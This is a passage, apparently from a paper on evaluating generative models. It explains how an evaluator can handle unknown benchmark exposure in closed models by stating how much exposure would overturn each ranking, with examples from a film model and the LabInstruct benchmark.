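For a closed model, nobody outside the company can calculate the lower end of the range. An evaluator can instead mark the exposure as unknown and state how much of it would overturn each comparison, as with the film model whose ten-point lead was secure only if exposure helped on less than a third of the items. On LabInstruct, the three leading generators would share the top tier. Exposure would have to help on at least 18% of the tasks to explain the gap between the lowest-scoring of the three and fourth-placed Wan 2.2, even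 in the case least favourable to the leaders. A laboratory choosing a generator could then discount the order within the top tier and test all three itself.
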